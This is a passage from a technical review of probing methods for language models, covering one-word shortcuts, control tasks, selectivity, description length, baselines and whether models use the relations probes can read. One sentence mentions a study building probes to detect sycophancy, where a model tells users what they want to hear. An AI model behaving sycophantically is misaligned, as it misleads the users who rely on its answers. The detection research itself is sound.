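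### Hiding one of the words

To check whether a dataset has a one-word shortcut, a researcher can retrain the probe with one word hidden. If the score barely changes, the test doesn't require detecting the relation. In Goel and colleagues' main comparison test, probes given only the second object were right 66 or 67 percent of the time, against 75 to 78 percent for the best probes given both. The second object alone was therefore enough for a fairly good score, but adding the first improved it.

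In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) found a probe that passed this check but still failed to generalize. They probed BERT for IsA using nine categories, including bird, insect, vehicle and building. The negatives were fairly hard. For "skyscraper", the true category was "building" and a false one was "vehicle", which also names a kind of object. Each word's vector came from a separate Wikipedia sentence, so BERT never processed the two words together. The probe had a hidden layer and also received the two vectors multiplied number by number, so the limit on additive scores didn't apply.

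| What the probe received | Category seen in training | Both words new |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, both words | 92.8% | 58.5% |
| BERT, category word only | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| Fixed word vectors, both words | 62.5% | 58.2% |

Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The middle row shows that the category word alone was useless, so the probe can't have reached 92.8 percent by learning that "bird" is a popular answer. But with new categories, its accuracy fell by 34 points, and BERT lost nearly all its advantage over fixed word vectors. Of the errors, 79.4 percent were false pairs that the probe accepted.

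A likely explanation is that the probe learned a separate test for each category. After enough examples of birds, it could tell whether a new word named a bird, which uses both words but doesn't require detecting IsA in general. BERT may still represent the general relation, because with only nine categories to divide between training and testing, the probe had very little from which to learn what all IsA pairs have in common. Ravichander and colleagues conclude only that they found no systematic IsA function that this kind of probe could discover.

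The researchers applied a similar check to fill-in-the-blank queries. BERT chose among the nine categories and completed sentences like "A robin is a ___" correctly for 68 percent of 576 words. With the relation removed ("robin ___"), it was correct for 31 percent. BERT did worse on full sentences in the plural, at 44 percent. For example, it classed a car as a vehicle but completed "cars are ___" with "trees". Removing the relation from the plural sentences lowered the score only to 40 percent, so the words expressing the relation made little difference there.

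### Copying from similar concepts

A probe can use another shortcut when only the first word of each test pair is new. *Modelling Commonsense Properties using Pre-Trained Bi-Encoders* (Gajbhiye, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2022) examines this shortcut. One question in a widely used test of 514 concepts and 50 properties is whether people eat peaches in summer. The training data lists apples, bananas, oranges and pears as eaten in summer, so a model can answer correctly just because peaches are similar to those fruits. In the same way, a probe trained on (taper, wax) and (tealight, wax) could accept (candle, wax) because candles are similar to tapers and tealights.

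Gajbhiye and colleagues measured how well similarity alone would do by giving each test concept the answer of the training concept with the most similar vector. This rule had an F1 score of 69 to 72 out of 100, depending on the vectors. An earlier study had estimated human performance at 67, so a high score on this test is very weak evidence that a model understands the properties.

They then trained BERT for the task using three kinds of data split. This training changes BERT's own weights, so the results are not strictly probe scores, but the test data has the same weakness.

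| What is new in the test set | F1 score | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 77.7 | 26.0 |
| Properties | 30.7 | 26.5 |
| Both | 25.2 | 26.0 |

With new concepts and new properties, BERT did no better than guessing. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 30.0.

Some of this failure came from training on too few properties. On a larger dataset with 3,350 properties, the same model scored 22.4 when both the concept and the property were new, compared with 8.6 for guessing. On the smaller dataset, first training BERT on 100,000 concept–property pairs taken from general statements, such as "Bananas are an important food staple in the tropics", raised the score from 25.2 to 46.0. The strict split therefore exposed the copying shortcut but also required the model to generalize from very few examples.

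### Reversed pairs and chains

Researchers also test whether a probe's predictions follow the logic of a relation. IsA has a direction, so a probe that accepts (dog, animal) should reject (animal, dog). IsA is also transitive, so a probe that accepts (humanoid, automaton) and (automaton, artifact) should accept (humanoid, artifact).

An additive probe can pass both tests. If it scores a pair by how much more general the second word is than the first, it will reject (animal, dog) but also accept (sofa, animal). Reversal is even less informative for MadeOf, where objects and materials are mostly different words. A probe that only checks whether the second word names a material will reject (wax, candle) because a candle isn't a material.

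The weakness of the transitivity test follows from the formula. For any additive probe,

score(A, C) = score(A, B) + score(B, C) − score(B, B)

Suppose the cut-off is zero and the probe doesn't accept a word as a kind of itself, so score(B, B) is zero or less. Then whenever the probe accepts the first two links, it must also accept the third. The probe can therefore be perfectly consistent along the chain without matching the two words.

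In *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, Lin and Ng (2022) joined BERT's hidden states for two words in separate sentences and gave each test pair the label of the most similar training pair. This probe was right on 72.6 percent of pairs overall, but on only 65.2 percent of true IsA pairs. They also tested 666 chains of three words. The probe predicted the third link in 66.2 percent of all chains, and in 82.4 percent of the chains where it had predicted the first two.

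Lin and Ng read the 82.4 percent as a shortfall, since a model that applied transitivity consistently would score 100. But the rise from 66.2 percent is also weak evidence that BERT has learned the rule even partly. The third link reuses the first word of one accepted pair and the second word of the other, so a probe that responds to single words would tend to accept it too. The nearest-neighbour rule isn't strictly additive, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but the probe could still use single words as a cue. In every true pair, the second word was more general than the first, whereas the false pairs joined words from two different branches of WordNet, with no fixed order of generality. The study also doesn't describe any step to keep test words out of the training set.

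### A stricter test on newer models

Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) combined several of these remedies in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*. They used a bilinear probe, which can match two separate words, and let no word appear in both training and testing, even in a different grammatical form. They took the two words of each pair from different sentences and discarded pairs that also occurred together in one sentence. They also trained the same probe on random vectors and subtracted its score. That probe can learn how common each label is, but nothing about words it wasn't trained on.

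The probe sorted pairs of nouns into seven classes. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the three language models on most measures. The last column gives the share of pairs that the probe labelled correctly in both orders. If a relation has a direction, the correct label for the reversed pair is the opposite relation.

| Class | Example | F1 | F1 minus random control | Right in both orders |
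|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | robin, bird | 0.49 | 0.25 | 25% |
| Hyponymy | bird, robin | 0.46 | 0.22 | 25% |
| Part to whole | leg, body | 0.32 | 0.27 | 7% |
| Whole to part | body, leg | 0.26 | 0.21 | 7% |
| Synonymy | coach, bus | 0.15 | 0.10 | 3% |
| Antonymy | day, night | 0.15 | 0.15 | 5% |
| Unrelated | (random pair) | 0.62 | 0.46 | – |

The probe was better at detecting that two words were unrelated than at identifying any relation between them. About half of its hypernymy score came from label frequency. It did even worse on reversed pairs, and it rarely classified both orders of a part-whole pair correctly.

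These scores are much lower than the ones Diera and Scherp got from the same model, especially for antonyms, which their probe identified 98 percent of the time. One plausible reason is that Diera and Scherp gave the model both words in one sentence, so it could relate them itself. But the two experiments also differed in their classes, measures, layers and word types, and Cao and colleagues had only 137 antonym pairs before counting repeated uses of the same words. Their bilinear probe may also have lowered the scores. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, it has nearly 17 million weights per relation, so it can easily fit details of the training words that don't carry over to new ones. The low scores are therefore better evidence about how well this probe generalizes than about how much the model encodes.

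To test transitivity, Cao and colleagues trained the probe only on direct links, such as gym and building, and tested it on longer ones, such as gym and object. Lin and Ng had included both kinds in training. The Llama probe beat its random control by an average of 0.15 for hypernymy and 0.12 for hyponymy over links of two to nine steps. The advantage shrank as the links grew longer, and at nine steps the probe did worse than the control.

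Cao and colleagues suggest that this is because people write about gyms and buildings in similar ways, for instance as places that contain things, while "object" appears in sentences about almost anything. If so, the probe succeeds on direct links partly because the two words appear in similar contexts, which would be little help in deciding that a gym is an object.

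## Does the accuracy come from the model or from the probe?

A probe may be accurate because it memorized facts during its own training and uses the hidden states only to identify the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue more generally, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from hidden states that preserve the input.

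### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang addressed this problem by giving the same probe a second task that the model can't have learned. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared, so "candle" might be tagged as a verb in every sentence. Nothing about English predicts these tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

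They trained several probes on the first layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three are equally good at real tagging, but the probe with 1,000 units can also memorize almost any tags it is given. Real tags follow patterns, so the probe may have learned those instead of memorizing, but its ability to memorize makes the 97.3 percent weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely reduced accuracy and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off parts of it during training, did not reliably help.

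### Random labels for word pairs

Adapting this to MadeOf by tossing a coin for each pair, so that (candle, wax) might become a "no", doesn't work if the test pairs are new. Every probe will score about 50 percent on these random labels, because nothing it memorized about the training pairs applies to the test pairs. Selectivity is then just accuracy on the real labels minus 50, which doesn't measure how well the probe memorizes.

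The random labels must be assigned to something that appears in both training and testing, such as the first word of each pair. If "candle" is randomly labeled "yes", then (candle, wax) and (candle, iron) both count as true. As an invented example, suppose a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer each label 90 percent of the real MadeOf pairs correctly, but score 60 and 85 percent on the random labels. Their selectivities are then 30 and 5 percentage points. The linear probe's 90 percent is better evidence about the model because that probe is poor at memorizing arbitrary facts about words. With a word-disjoint split, accuracy on the random labels falls to chance because the split already prevents the probe from succeeding by memorizing individual words.

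A more demanding control preserves how common each word is and scrambles only the matching. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* used a similar control. Hidden states copied from early in the reasoning led to the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. In one control task, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 real probes they reported beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in area under the ROC curve on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

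For MadeOf, the researcher would shuffle labels among pairs with the same second word. If wax is the right answer for 70 percent of the objects paired with it, it is still labeled right for 70 percent after the shuffle, but chance now decides whether candles are among them. If the real probe scores higher than this control, the difference can't come from how often each material is right.

Many papers shuffle labels without any such structure. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe that can weigh hidden states from many tokens predicted DeepSeek-R1's final multiple-choice answer with 88 percent accuracy, while a linear probe scored 32 percent. When the first probe was trained on random labels, it scored 28 percent. If the test questions were new, no probe could have done much better than guessing on random labels, however well it memorized. This test can therefore reveal a leak between the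 training and test data, but it doesn't measure how much the probe can memorize.

Control scores also depend partly on the model. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) got 74 percent of random tags right, only 20 points below its score on real tags. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although another test suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states can't help a probe predict random labels. They probably can, because they identify the word, and some models make the word easier to identify than others.

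### Why the amount of information can't settle the question

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that the choice between "the model encodes it" and "the probe learned it" is a false one. They treated probing as an attempt to measure the information that a hidden state R carries about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before R is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left afterward. If half the pairs in a dataset are true MadeOf pairs, H(T) is 1 bit. A probe's average loss on the whole population of examples can't be lower than H(T | R), so a probe with lower loss gives a closer estimate. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can build, and restricting it to keep it selective only makes the estimate worse.

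But the model computes R from the sentence S, and computation can't add information about the label:

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

If every sentence produces a different hidden state, one could in principle recover the sentence from R, and the two sides are equal. Pimentel and colleagues treated this uniqueness as a mild assumption. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved that, in standard models that read from left to right, different prompts give different hidden states at the last token, except in cases with probability zero. They also found no two prompts with the same state in billions of comparisons on six models. The proof covers models with random weights as well as trained ones, but it assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding could create exceptions.

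Anyone who knows what candles are made of can determine the label for "The word candle relates to wax" from the two words, so the sentence carries the full bit of information about the label. The hidden state also carries that bit, even in a network that has never been trained. The amount of information therefore can't show whether a model has learned anything about candles.

The argument is sound, but a probe that could extract the full bit of information would itself have to contain the knowledge of what everything is made of. Models differ in how much the probe has to learn, which Pimentel and colleagues called ease of extraction. They urged researchers to define it but did not offer a definition.

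They also asked why a probe should be penalized for memorizing, when people learn what words mean by memorizing them. This point has some force for commonsense relations, because the fact that candles are made of wax doesn't follow from any general rule. Either the model or the probe has to memorize it, and a control is meant to show which one did.

Their own experiments ended up measuring how easily a probe could extract the information. They compared BERT with static word vectors. On part-of-speech tagging, the estimated amount of information was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages, and in several others it was lower. The true amount cannot be lower, because BERT's hidden states also identify the word. The probes had too little data to extract everything.

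### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

A month earlier, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had proposed a way to measure how easy it is to predict labels from hidden states. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the labels are easy to predict from the hidden states, she needs very few bits.

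Alice and Bob divide the examples into blocks. She sends the first block of t₁ labels without any prediction, at a cost of log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both then train the same probe on that block. Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(y)

where the sum covers all the later labels and p(y) is the probability that the latest probe gives to the correct one.

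In a hypothetical example, 1,000 MadeOf pairs labelled yes or no are split into blocks of 100, 300 and 600. The first block takes 100 bits for any model. With model A, the probe gives the right label a probability of 0.9 throughout the second block and 0.95 throughout the third, which adds 46 and 44 bits. With model B, the probability is 0.6 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, which adds 221 and 44 bits. The totals are 190 bits for model A and 365 for model B. The final probes are equally good, but the one for model B needed more examples to get there.

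In Voita and Titov's second method, Alice sends a compressed version of the probe itself, so a more complicated probe takes more bits. The two methods gave similar results. On ELMo's initial word vectors, which don't include context, a probe was 96.3 percent accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags and 93.7 percent accurate on the real ones. But sending the random tags took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while the real tags took fewer bits in all ten.

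They also replaced ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. One of their tasks, close to the subject of this report, was to name the relation between two marked words in a sentence, such as "shaman" and "herbs" in "The shaman cured him with herbs". The trained model's first layer gave 75 percent accuracy at 8,800 bits, the random one 69 percent at 11,800, and the word vectors alone 56 percent at 15,900. On this task, ranking the three by accuracy or by bit count gives the same order.

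Description length distinguishes regular labels from arbitrary ones, but it can be short even when the probe has learned a shortcut instead of the relation. If "wax" appears only in true pairs, a probe needs few examples to learn that, so the labels take few bits to encode.

### What the score should beat

Guessing is usually too weak a baseline for judging a probe's accuracy. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe sorted descriptions into ten emotions with 63.6 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 10 percent. But a simple classifier that used only the words of the text scored 54.6 percent, and a probe on the token vectors that enter the first layer scored 54.5 percent. The model's layers therefore added only about 9 points to the accuracy available from the words alone.

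*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sets the rule that a probe gets credit only for its margin over the strongest baseline without access to hidden states. That margin can be small. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared probes for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with classifiers that used only the text of the response. In area under the ROC curve, the text classifiers came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probes on Gemma-3-12B and within 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama 3.1 8B.

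For word pairs, a classifier that only counts words is a weak baseline under a word-disjoint split, because none of the test words appear in its training data and its predictions are just guesses. Static word vectors are a stronger baseline because they also carry information about words absent from that training data.

Henlein and Mehler (2022), in *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?*, made this comparison for three relations between everyday concepts. They gave a classifier the vector for one word, such as "fridge", and had it choose among five rooms. Similarly, it chose among six objects for words naming parts, and among six actions for words naming things involved in them. For the language models, they took the word's vector from simple sentences such as "This is a fridge". The scores below measure how closely the classifier's choices tracked the proportions in the data, from 0 for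 no relation to 1 for a perfect match.

| Relation | Example | Best static vectors | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and room | fridge, kitchen | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Part and whole | compartment, fridge | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Object and action | book, read | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The static vectors nearly matched the language models on two relations and slightly beat them on parts, where BERT's best score was only 0.49. One reason may be that the experiment gave the language models little chance to use context, their main advantage. The classifier also saw only one word of each pair, so it could succeed by learning a separate test for each room.

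The third baseline is the same network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scan found regions that seemed to respond to photographs of people. The paper shows a similar effect in a BERT with random weights, where a probe predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive. The probe can do this because a random network still passes on information about which words it received, and the probe can learn that some words are favorable.

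A random network helps a probe less when the answer has to be computed. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studied small models that learned to follow a permutation for several steps, and probes on an untrained version scored within 0.008 of chance. If the test reuses training words, MadeOf is probably closer to the film reviews than to the permutation task, because a probe that has memorized the answers only needs to identify the words.

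### When a baseline does almost as well

If a probe scores about the same on a trained network and an untrained one, its score isn't evidence of learning. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports this result for a network that designs molecules. A probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one. The paper doesn't present its probe scores as evidence of learned chemistry, but it doesn't conclude that the network learned none. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so training had taught it something that these probes couldn't detect.

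Static vectors are different because they are also learned from text. If they score as well as BERT on objects and rooms, BERT may well have learned which room a fridge belongs in. But a much simpler method can learn enough to get the same score, so the score is no evidence that BERT has learned anything beyond facts about single words.

Two similar scores can also have different causes. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged parts of speech with 96.6 percent accuracy from ELMo's second layer and 96.3 percent from an untrained network, but selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Word identity was harder to use in the trained layer, so the probe there must have relied more on something else, presumably grammatical information that ELMo had learned.

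### Comparing a direction with people's judgments

Researchers can learn more from a probe by checking it against something finer than the labels it was trained on. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this for the plausibility of events. Their sentences described events that were probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) or inconceivable (with yesterday). For each pair of categories, they took matched sentences that differed in little besides category, subtracted one hidden state from the other at the final full stop, and averaged the differences. The average is a direction, and a sentence's position along it is its score.

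They found the directions on one dataset and tested them on three others. Some test pairs contained the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", so counting words could not distinguish them. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions classified sentences at least as well as the probability the model assigned to the whole sentence, and often much better. Results for smaller models were mixed.

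The researchers then used each sentence's position along three of the directions to predict how people would classify it. For Gemma-2-9B, the table compares these predictions with ones based on sentence probability.

| Event | People who said "possible" | Predicted from directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
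| Staying awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The directions came from sentences with clear-cut labels, but the five-days example, about which people disagreed, fell in between. Memorizing the labels would not explain that position. However, Lepori and colleagues turned positions into predictions by fitting a further classifier to people's answers, which weakens this evidence. The same kind of classifier did worse when fitted to random directions or to the directions in which hidden states vary most.

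The study tested whole events rather than relations between concepts. To run a similar test for MadeOf, researchers could ask people to rate the extent to which various objects are made of wax, then check whether crayons and waxed paper score between candles and nails.

### Predicting hidden states from features

*Beyond Decodability* uses an encoding probe, which predicts hidden states from a set of known features, whereas an ordinary probe predicts a feature from hidden states. The researchers measure the probe's error as the share of variation in the hidden states that it fails to predict. They then remove one group of features, refit the probe and measure the error again. If the error rises, the removed features carried information about the hidden states that the remaining features didn't.

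A probe for grammar may only be recognizing words. For BERT, removing either word information or grammatical information raised the error, though removing word information raised it more. So the grammatical features were not just a by-product of word identity, at least as far as static word vectors can represent it.

A feature can be easy to decode from a model's representations but contribute little to them. In a speech model fine-tuned to recognize speakers, an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from the top layers. But removing the speech-sound features from the encoding probe barely changed its error in those layers, where nearly all the variation came from who was speaking.

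The paper didn't test commonsense relations, but a researcher could predict the hidden state at "wax" from vectors for both words, with and without a feature marking whether MadeOf links them. If error rose without that feature, that would suggest that the model represents more than the two words separately. The features would also have to include other links between the words, such as how often they occur together, or the effects of those links could be attributed to MadeOf. A small rise in error would be hard to interpret, because a model might depend heavily on a direction that accounts for very little of the variation in the hidden state.

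### What a well-controlled score supports

Suppose a probe on Llama's hidden states labels MadeOf pairs well when both words are new to the probe and the false pairs are made by swapping materials. Suppose it also beats the control with shuffled labels, and learns faster and scores higher than the same probe on Llama with random weights. These results would show that training made MadeOf easier for this kind of probe to extract from Llama's hidden states, for the sentences and objects in the test. That is good evidence that Llama encodes the relation. If the probe also clearly beats one that uses static vectors, Llama's hidden states offer more than those vectors do.

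She can't conclude from the score that Llama encodes (candle, MadeOf, wax), because the score is an average over many pairs and the probe may have got this one wrong. She also can't tell from the score whether Llama uses the candle's material when it answers that a candle left on a hot deck will melt.

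## If a probe can read a relation, does the model use it?

A model may encode a candle's material without using it to choose between "melt" and "rust". A hidden state has to support many possible continuations, such as how the candle smells, what it cost or who left it outside, so it holds a lot of information that is irrelevant to that choice.

Information can be present and have no effect because a probe and the output head may read the final hidden state h along different directions, w for the probe and u_melt − u_rust for the choice between the two words. Adding c · w to h changes the gap between the two words' scores by

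c (u_melt − u_rust) · w

If the direction the probe reads is at right angles to the direction that affects the model's answer, the probe's output can change from "wax" to "steel" while the answer stays the same. When the probe reads an earlier layer, later layers could still move the information onto the direction that affects the answer, but they may not.

### A property that could not help

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on sentence pairs in which one property never varied, so it couldn't help the models choose an answer. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. From a collection of about 393,000 pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They made similar sets in which every subject or every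 object was singular. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model on the same number of pairs from the whole collection, where these properties varied.

They then probed the models' sentence vectors for each property, using separate sentences in which that property varied. The probe's training and test sentences shared no words that carried the property. The table gives the probe's accuracy for one of their models, a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence in both directions. Guessing would score 50 percent.

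| Property | Varied, pretrained word vectors | Never varied, pretrained word vectors | Varied, random word vectors | Never varied, random word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Probe accuracy was almost the same whether or not the property varied in training. Much of that accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors, which held information about tense and number before the model was trained on the inference task. But even when the word vectors started out random, the probe stayed above chance, and its accuracy still didn't depend on whether the property had been useful for the task.

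A model trained only on past-tense sentences doesn't need to learn to ignore tense, so its answers might still change if the tense did. The researchers didn't test that, but their second experiment addresses this gap better. They trained models to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings. The presence of the c varied but didn't help with the task, so the best policy was to ignore it. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a c with accuracy well above chance. Smaller models kept less of this information and did the task equally well.

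These were small models from before the transformer, the design behind BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, and each was trained on a single task. A modern language model learns to predict every kind of text, so nearly any relation helps it predict some of that text. It might encode (candle, MadeOf, wax) because that helps it complete "a candle is made of ___", but not use the relation to answer the question about the hot deck.

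### A gap between the probe and the answer

Ding and Zhang studied larger models, using questions from CLadder, a test of causal reasoning. They trained a probe only on questions where the evidence and common sense agreed, then applied it unchanged to 80 yes-or-no questions where the evidence contradicted common sense. The probe was nearly always right on these 80, while the models' own answers were right about half the time or less. The gap was 62 percentage points on the smallest model and 50 on the largest, which has 144 times as many parameters.

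They sort the possible outcomes into four.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe right** | The information is available and the answer agrees with it | "Causal tongue-tie": the information is available but the answer goes against it |
| **Probe wrong** | "Causal parrot": a right answer with no sign of the information behind it | No sign of the information, and a wrong answer |

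A test that scores only answers can't distinguish the table's two rows. But the table doesn't show whether a model uses the relation it encodes. A model that encodes the candle's material but answers "melt" because of the word "candle" would be in the top-left cell, and so would a model that inferred the answer from the candle being made of wax.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) compared a probe of Llama 3.1 8B with the model's own answers. Both classified 920 user requests by whether they called for outside information, for processing, and for a change to the world such as a booking. Both were right on 64 percent of requests, only the probe on 30 percent, only the model on 4 percent, and neither on 2 percent. The comparison favors the probe, which was trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the model was given written definitions and four examples.

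As a control, Ding and Zhang gave each cause-and-effect pair a random label, and the probe's accuracy fell to between 64 and 69 percent. Randomly chosen directions did about as badly. They also passed hidden states from earlier layers directly to the model's output head, which gave the right answer only 50 to 58 percent of the time, so the information the probe read at those layers was not yet in the direction that determines the answer. They then reworded the questions in five ways. Probes trained and tested on the same wording were at least 95 percent accurate, but probes tested on a different wording averaged 67 percent, and some did no better than guessing.

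### What the probe may have been reading

The probe's label is the weakest part of this evidence. Ding and Zhang paired each prompt with one that reversed the question, such as "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" and "Does lung cancer cause smoking?" A probe can tell these apart from the order of the terms alone, and the researchers acknowledge that the label is partly confounded with the format of the question.

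The reported scores suggest that the probe may have had an easier test than the model. Several models have a probe accuracy of 0.994, which no whole number of right answers out of 80 can produce. It matches 159 out of 160, and there would be 160 prompts if each question appeared in both orders. The scores for the models' own answers fit a total of 80. The random-label control wouldn't have exposed the problem, because it gave both versions of a question the same label. A probe that read only the order of the terms would score near chance on that control but be nearly perfect on the real task.

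Ding and Zhang therefore base their claim about the probe on a second, cleaner set of questions, which separates direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. It has six groups of 24 questions. The probe and the model it was tested on, Qwen2.5-14B, both got all 144 right, with the model answering "yes" to the 48 questions about direct causes and "no" to the other 96. So in the main version of this test, the questions that give the best evidence about the probe show no gap between its accuracy and the model's.

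The models' wrong answers also may not be the return to common sense that Ding and Zhang describe. The evidence contradicted common sense in all 80 questions, so a model that always gave the commonsense answer would have scored close to zero. A score near 50 percent looks more like that of a model whose answers depend little on the question. Two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B, answered "yes" every time and were right on 47.5 percent of the questions, the share for which "yes" was correct. The 72-billion-parameter model answered "yes" to over 92 percent.

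Other answer formats gave very different results. Qwen2.5-7B was right 26 percent of the time when asked whether the first thing caused the second, but 99 percent when choosing between an arrow from cause to effect and the reverse. Ding and Zhang conclude that the yes-or-no format stops the model from outputting what it has computed. That may be part of the reason, but choosing between arrows also seems easier. An arrow from smoking to cancer also matches common sense, so a model can pick it without using the fact that, in this story, smoking *prevents* cancer.

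### Three edits to the hidden states

Ding and Zhang tested whether Qwen2.5-7B uses the information by editing its last-layer hidden states and observing the output.

In the first edit, they removed a direction. They took the hidden states for pairs of prompts that asked a question both ways round, found the direction v along which the two members of a pair differed most, and replaced each hidden state h with

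h − (v · h) v

They then compared the model's next-word probabilities for the two prompts in each pair using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Across 30 pairs, the edit cut the divergence by 96 percent. Removing a random direction changed it by less than 1 percent, and removing a direction found in the same way as the original, but from nonsense questions, cut it by 32 percent.

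Some of the 96 percent probably follows from how Ding and Zhang chose v, though they take it as a sign that the model uses the direction. If two hidden states differ mainly along one direction, removing it makes them nearly the same, so at the last layer the output head produces similar outputs for both. This would happen whatever the direction represented. They also tried LEACE, which is designed to remove all the label information a linear probe can read, and it cut the difference by only 22 percent. If the label information had been driving the output, LEACE should have had a large effect too. More likely, much of the 96 percent came from other differences between the prompts.

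Counting how many answers change is a more direct measure. Tiwari and colleagues removed the whole direction of their truthfulness probe from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and found that 18.1 percent of the model's true-or-false answers flipped, compared with 0.7 percent when they removed 16 random features. This is fair evidence that the model uses the direction to some extent. A small effect would not have shown that the model doesn't use it, because the same information may also lie along other directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends training a new probe after such an edit to check whether the information is gone.

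The second edit changed only v · h and left the rest of the hidden state alone. Ding and Zhang first set v · h to its average value on the commonsense questions, then pushed it two standard deviations further. Accuracy changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points, about the same as with a random direction. With 80 questions the margin of error is around 11 points, so they treat the result as inconclusive. The first change was also small, because the averages for the two sets of questions were only about half a standard deviation apart.

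The third edit used the 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly. For each one, it replaced the whole hidden state at the last token with one from a commonsense question that the model had answered correctly. This corrected 24 of the 42 answers, or 57 percent. A hidden state from a randomly chosen question corrected 13, and putting back the question's own state corrected none.

The 57 percent is weak evidence of use, though it is the most striking of the three numbers. Only the output head remains after the last layer, so a model that receives another question's final state gives that question's answer. The edit counts as a correction whenever that answer is also correct for the new question. For example, if we copied the final state from a question about a nail into the one about the candle on the deck, the model would answer "rust", and we would learn nothing about whether it had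 used the information about wax. Copying a state at an earlier layer would be more informative, because the model would still have to combine it with the rest of the prompt.

### Relations between shapes

A study of geometry comes closer to MadeOf, because its probe had to identify how two things are related. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave eight models text descriptions of engineering sketches, listing each line or circle with its measurements. The models had to say how two shapes were related by choosing one of seven relations, such as parallel or tangent, or "none". On the same 2,000 pairs per model, probes had F1 scores between 0.68 and 0.73, while the models' own choices scored between 0.03 and 0.34. Guessing would score about 0.13. Mistral-7B scored lowest because it answered "coincident" 99.8 percent of the time.

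Liang and colleagues tried to correct for this bias by measuring how likely each model was to give each label when the prompt had no real content. This raised the scores to between 0.14 and 0.38, still far below the probes' scores. Training three of the models a little further on 400 labelled pairs worked much better, raising their scores from 0.09–0.14 to 0.64–0.70. Probes trained on the same pairs scored slightly lower, at 0.61–0.63, and classifiers that used only the sketches' measurements scored at most 0.48.

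So the hidden states helped both the probes and the retrained models. But as Liang and colleagues point out, further training can change the hidden states as well as the way the model turns them into answers. The improvement therefore doesn't prove that the models already encoded the relations and only had to learn to use them in their answers.

They also corrupted the hidden states for one shape and then restored them. This repaired many of the probe's predictions that the corruption had changed, but it is not evidence about the models' answers.

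### Unused, or used and not expressed?

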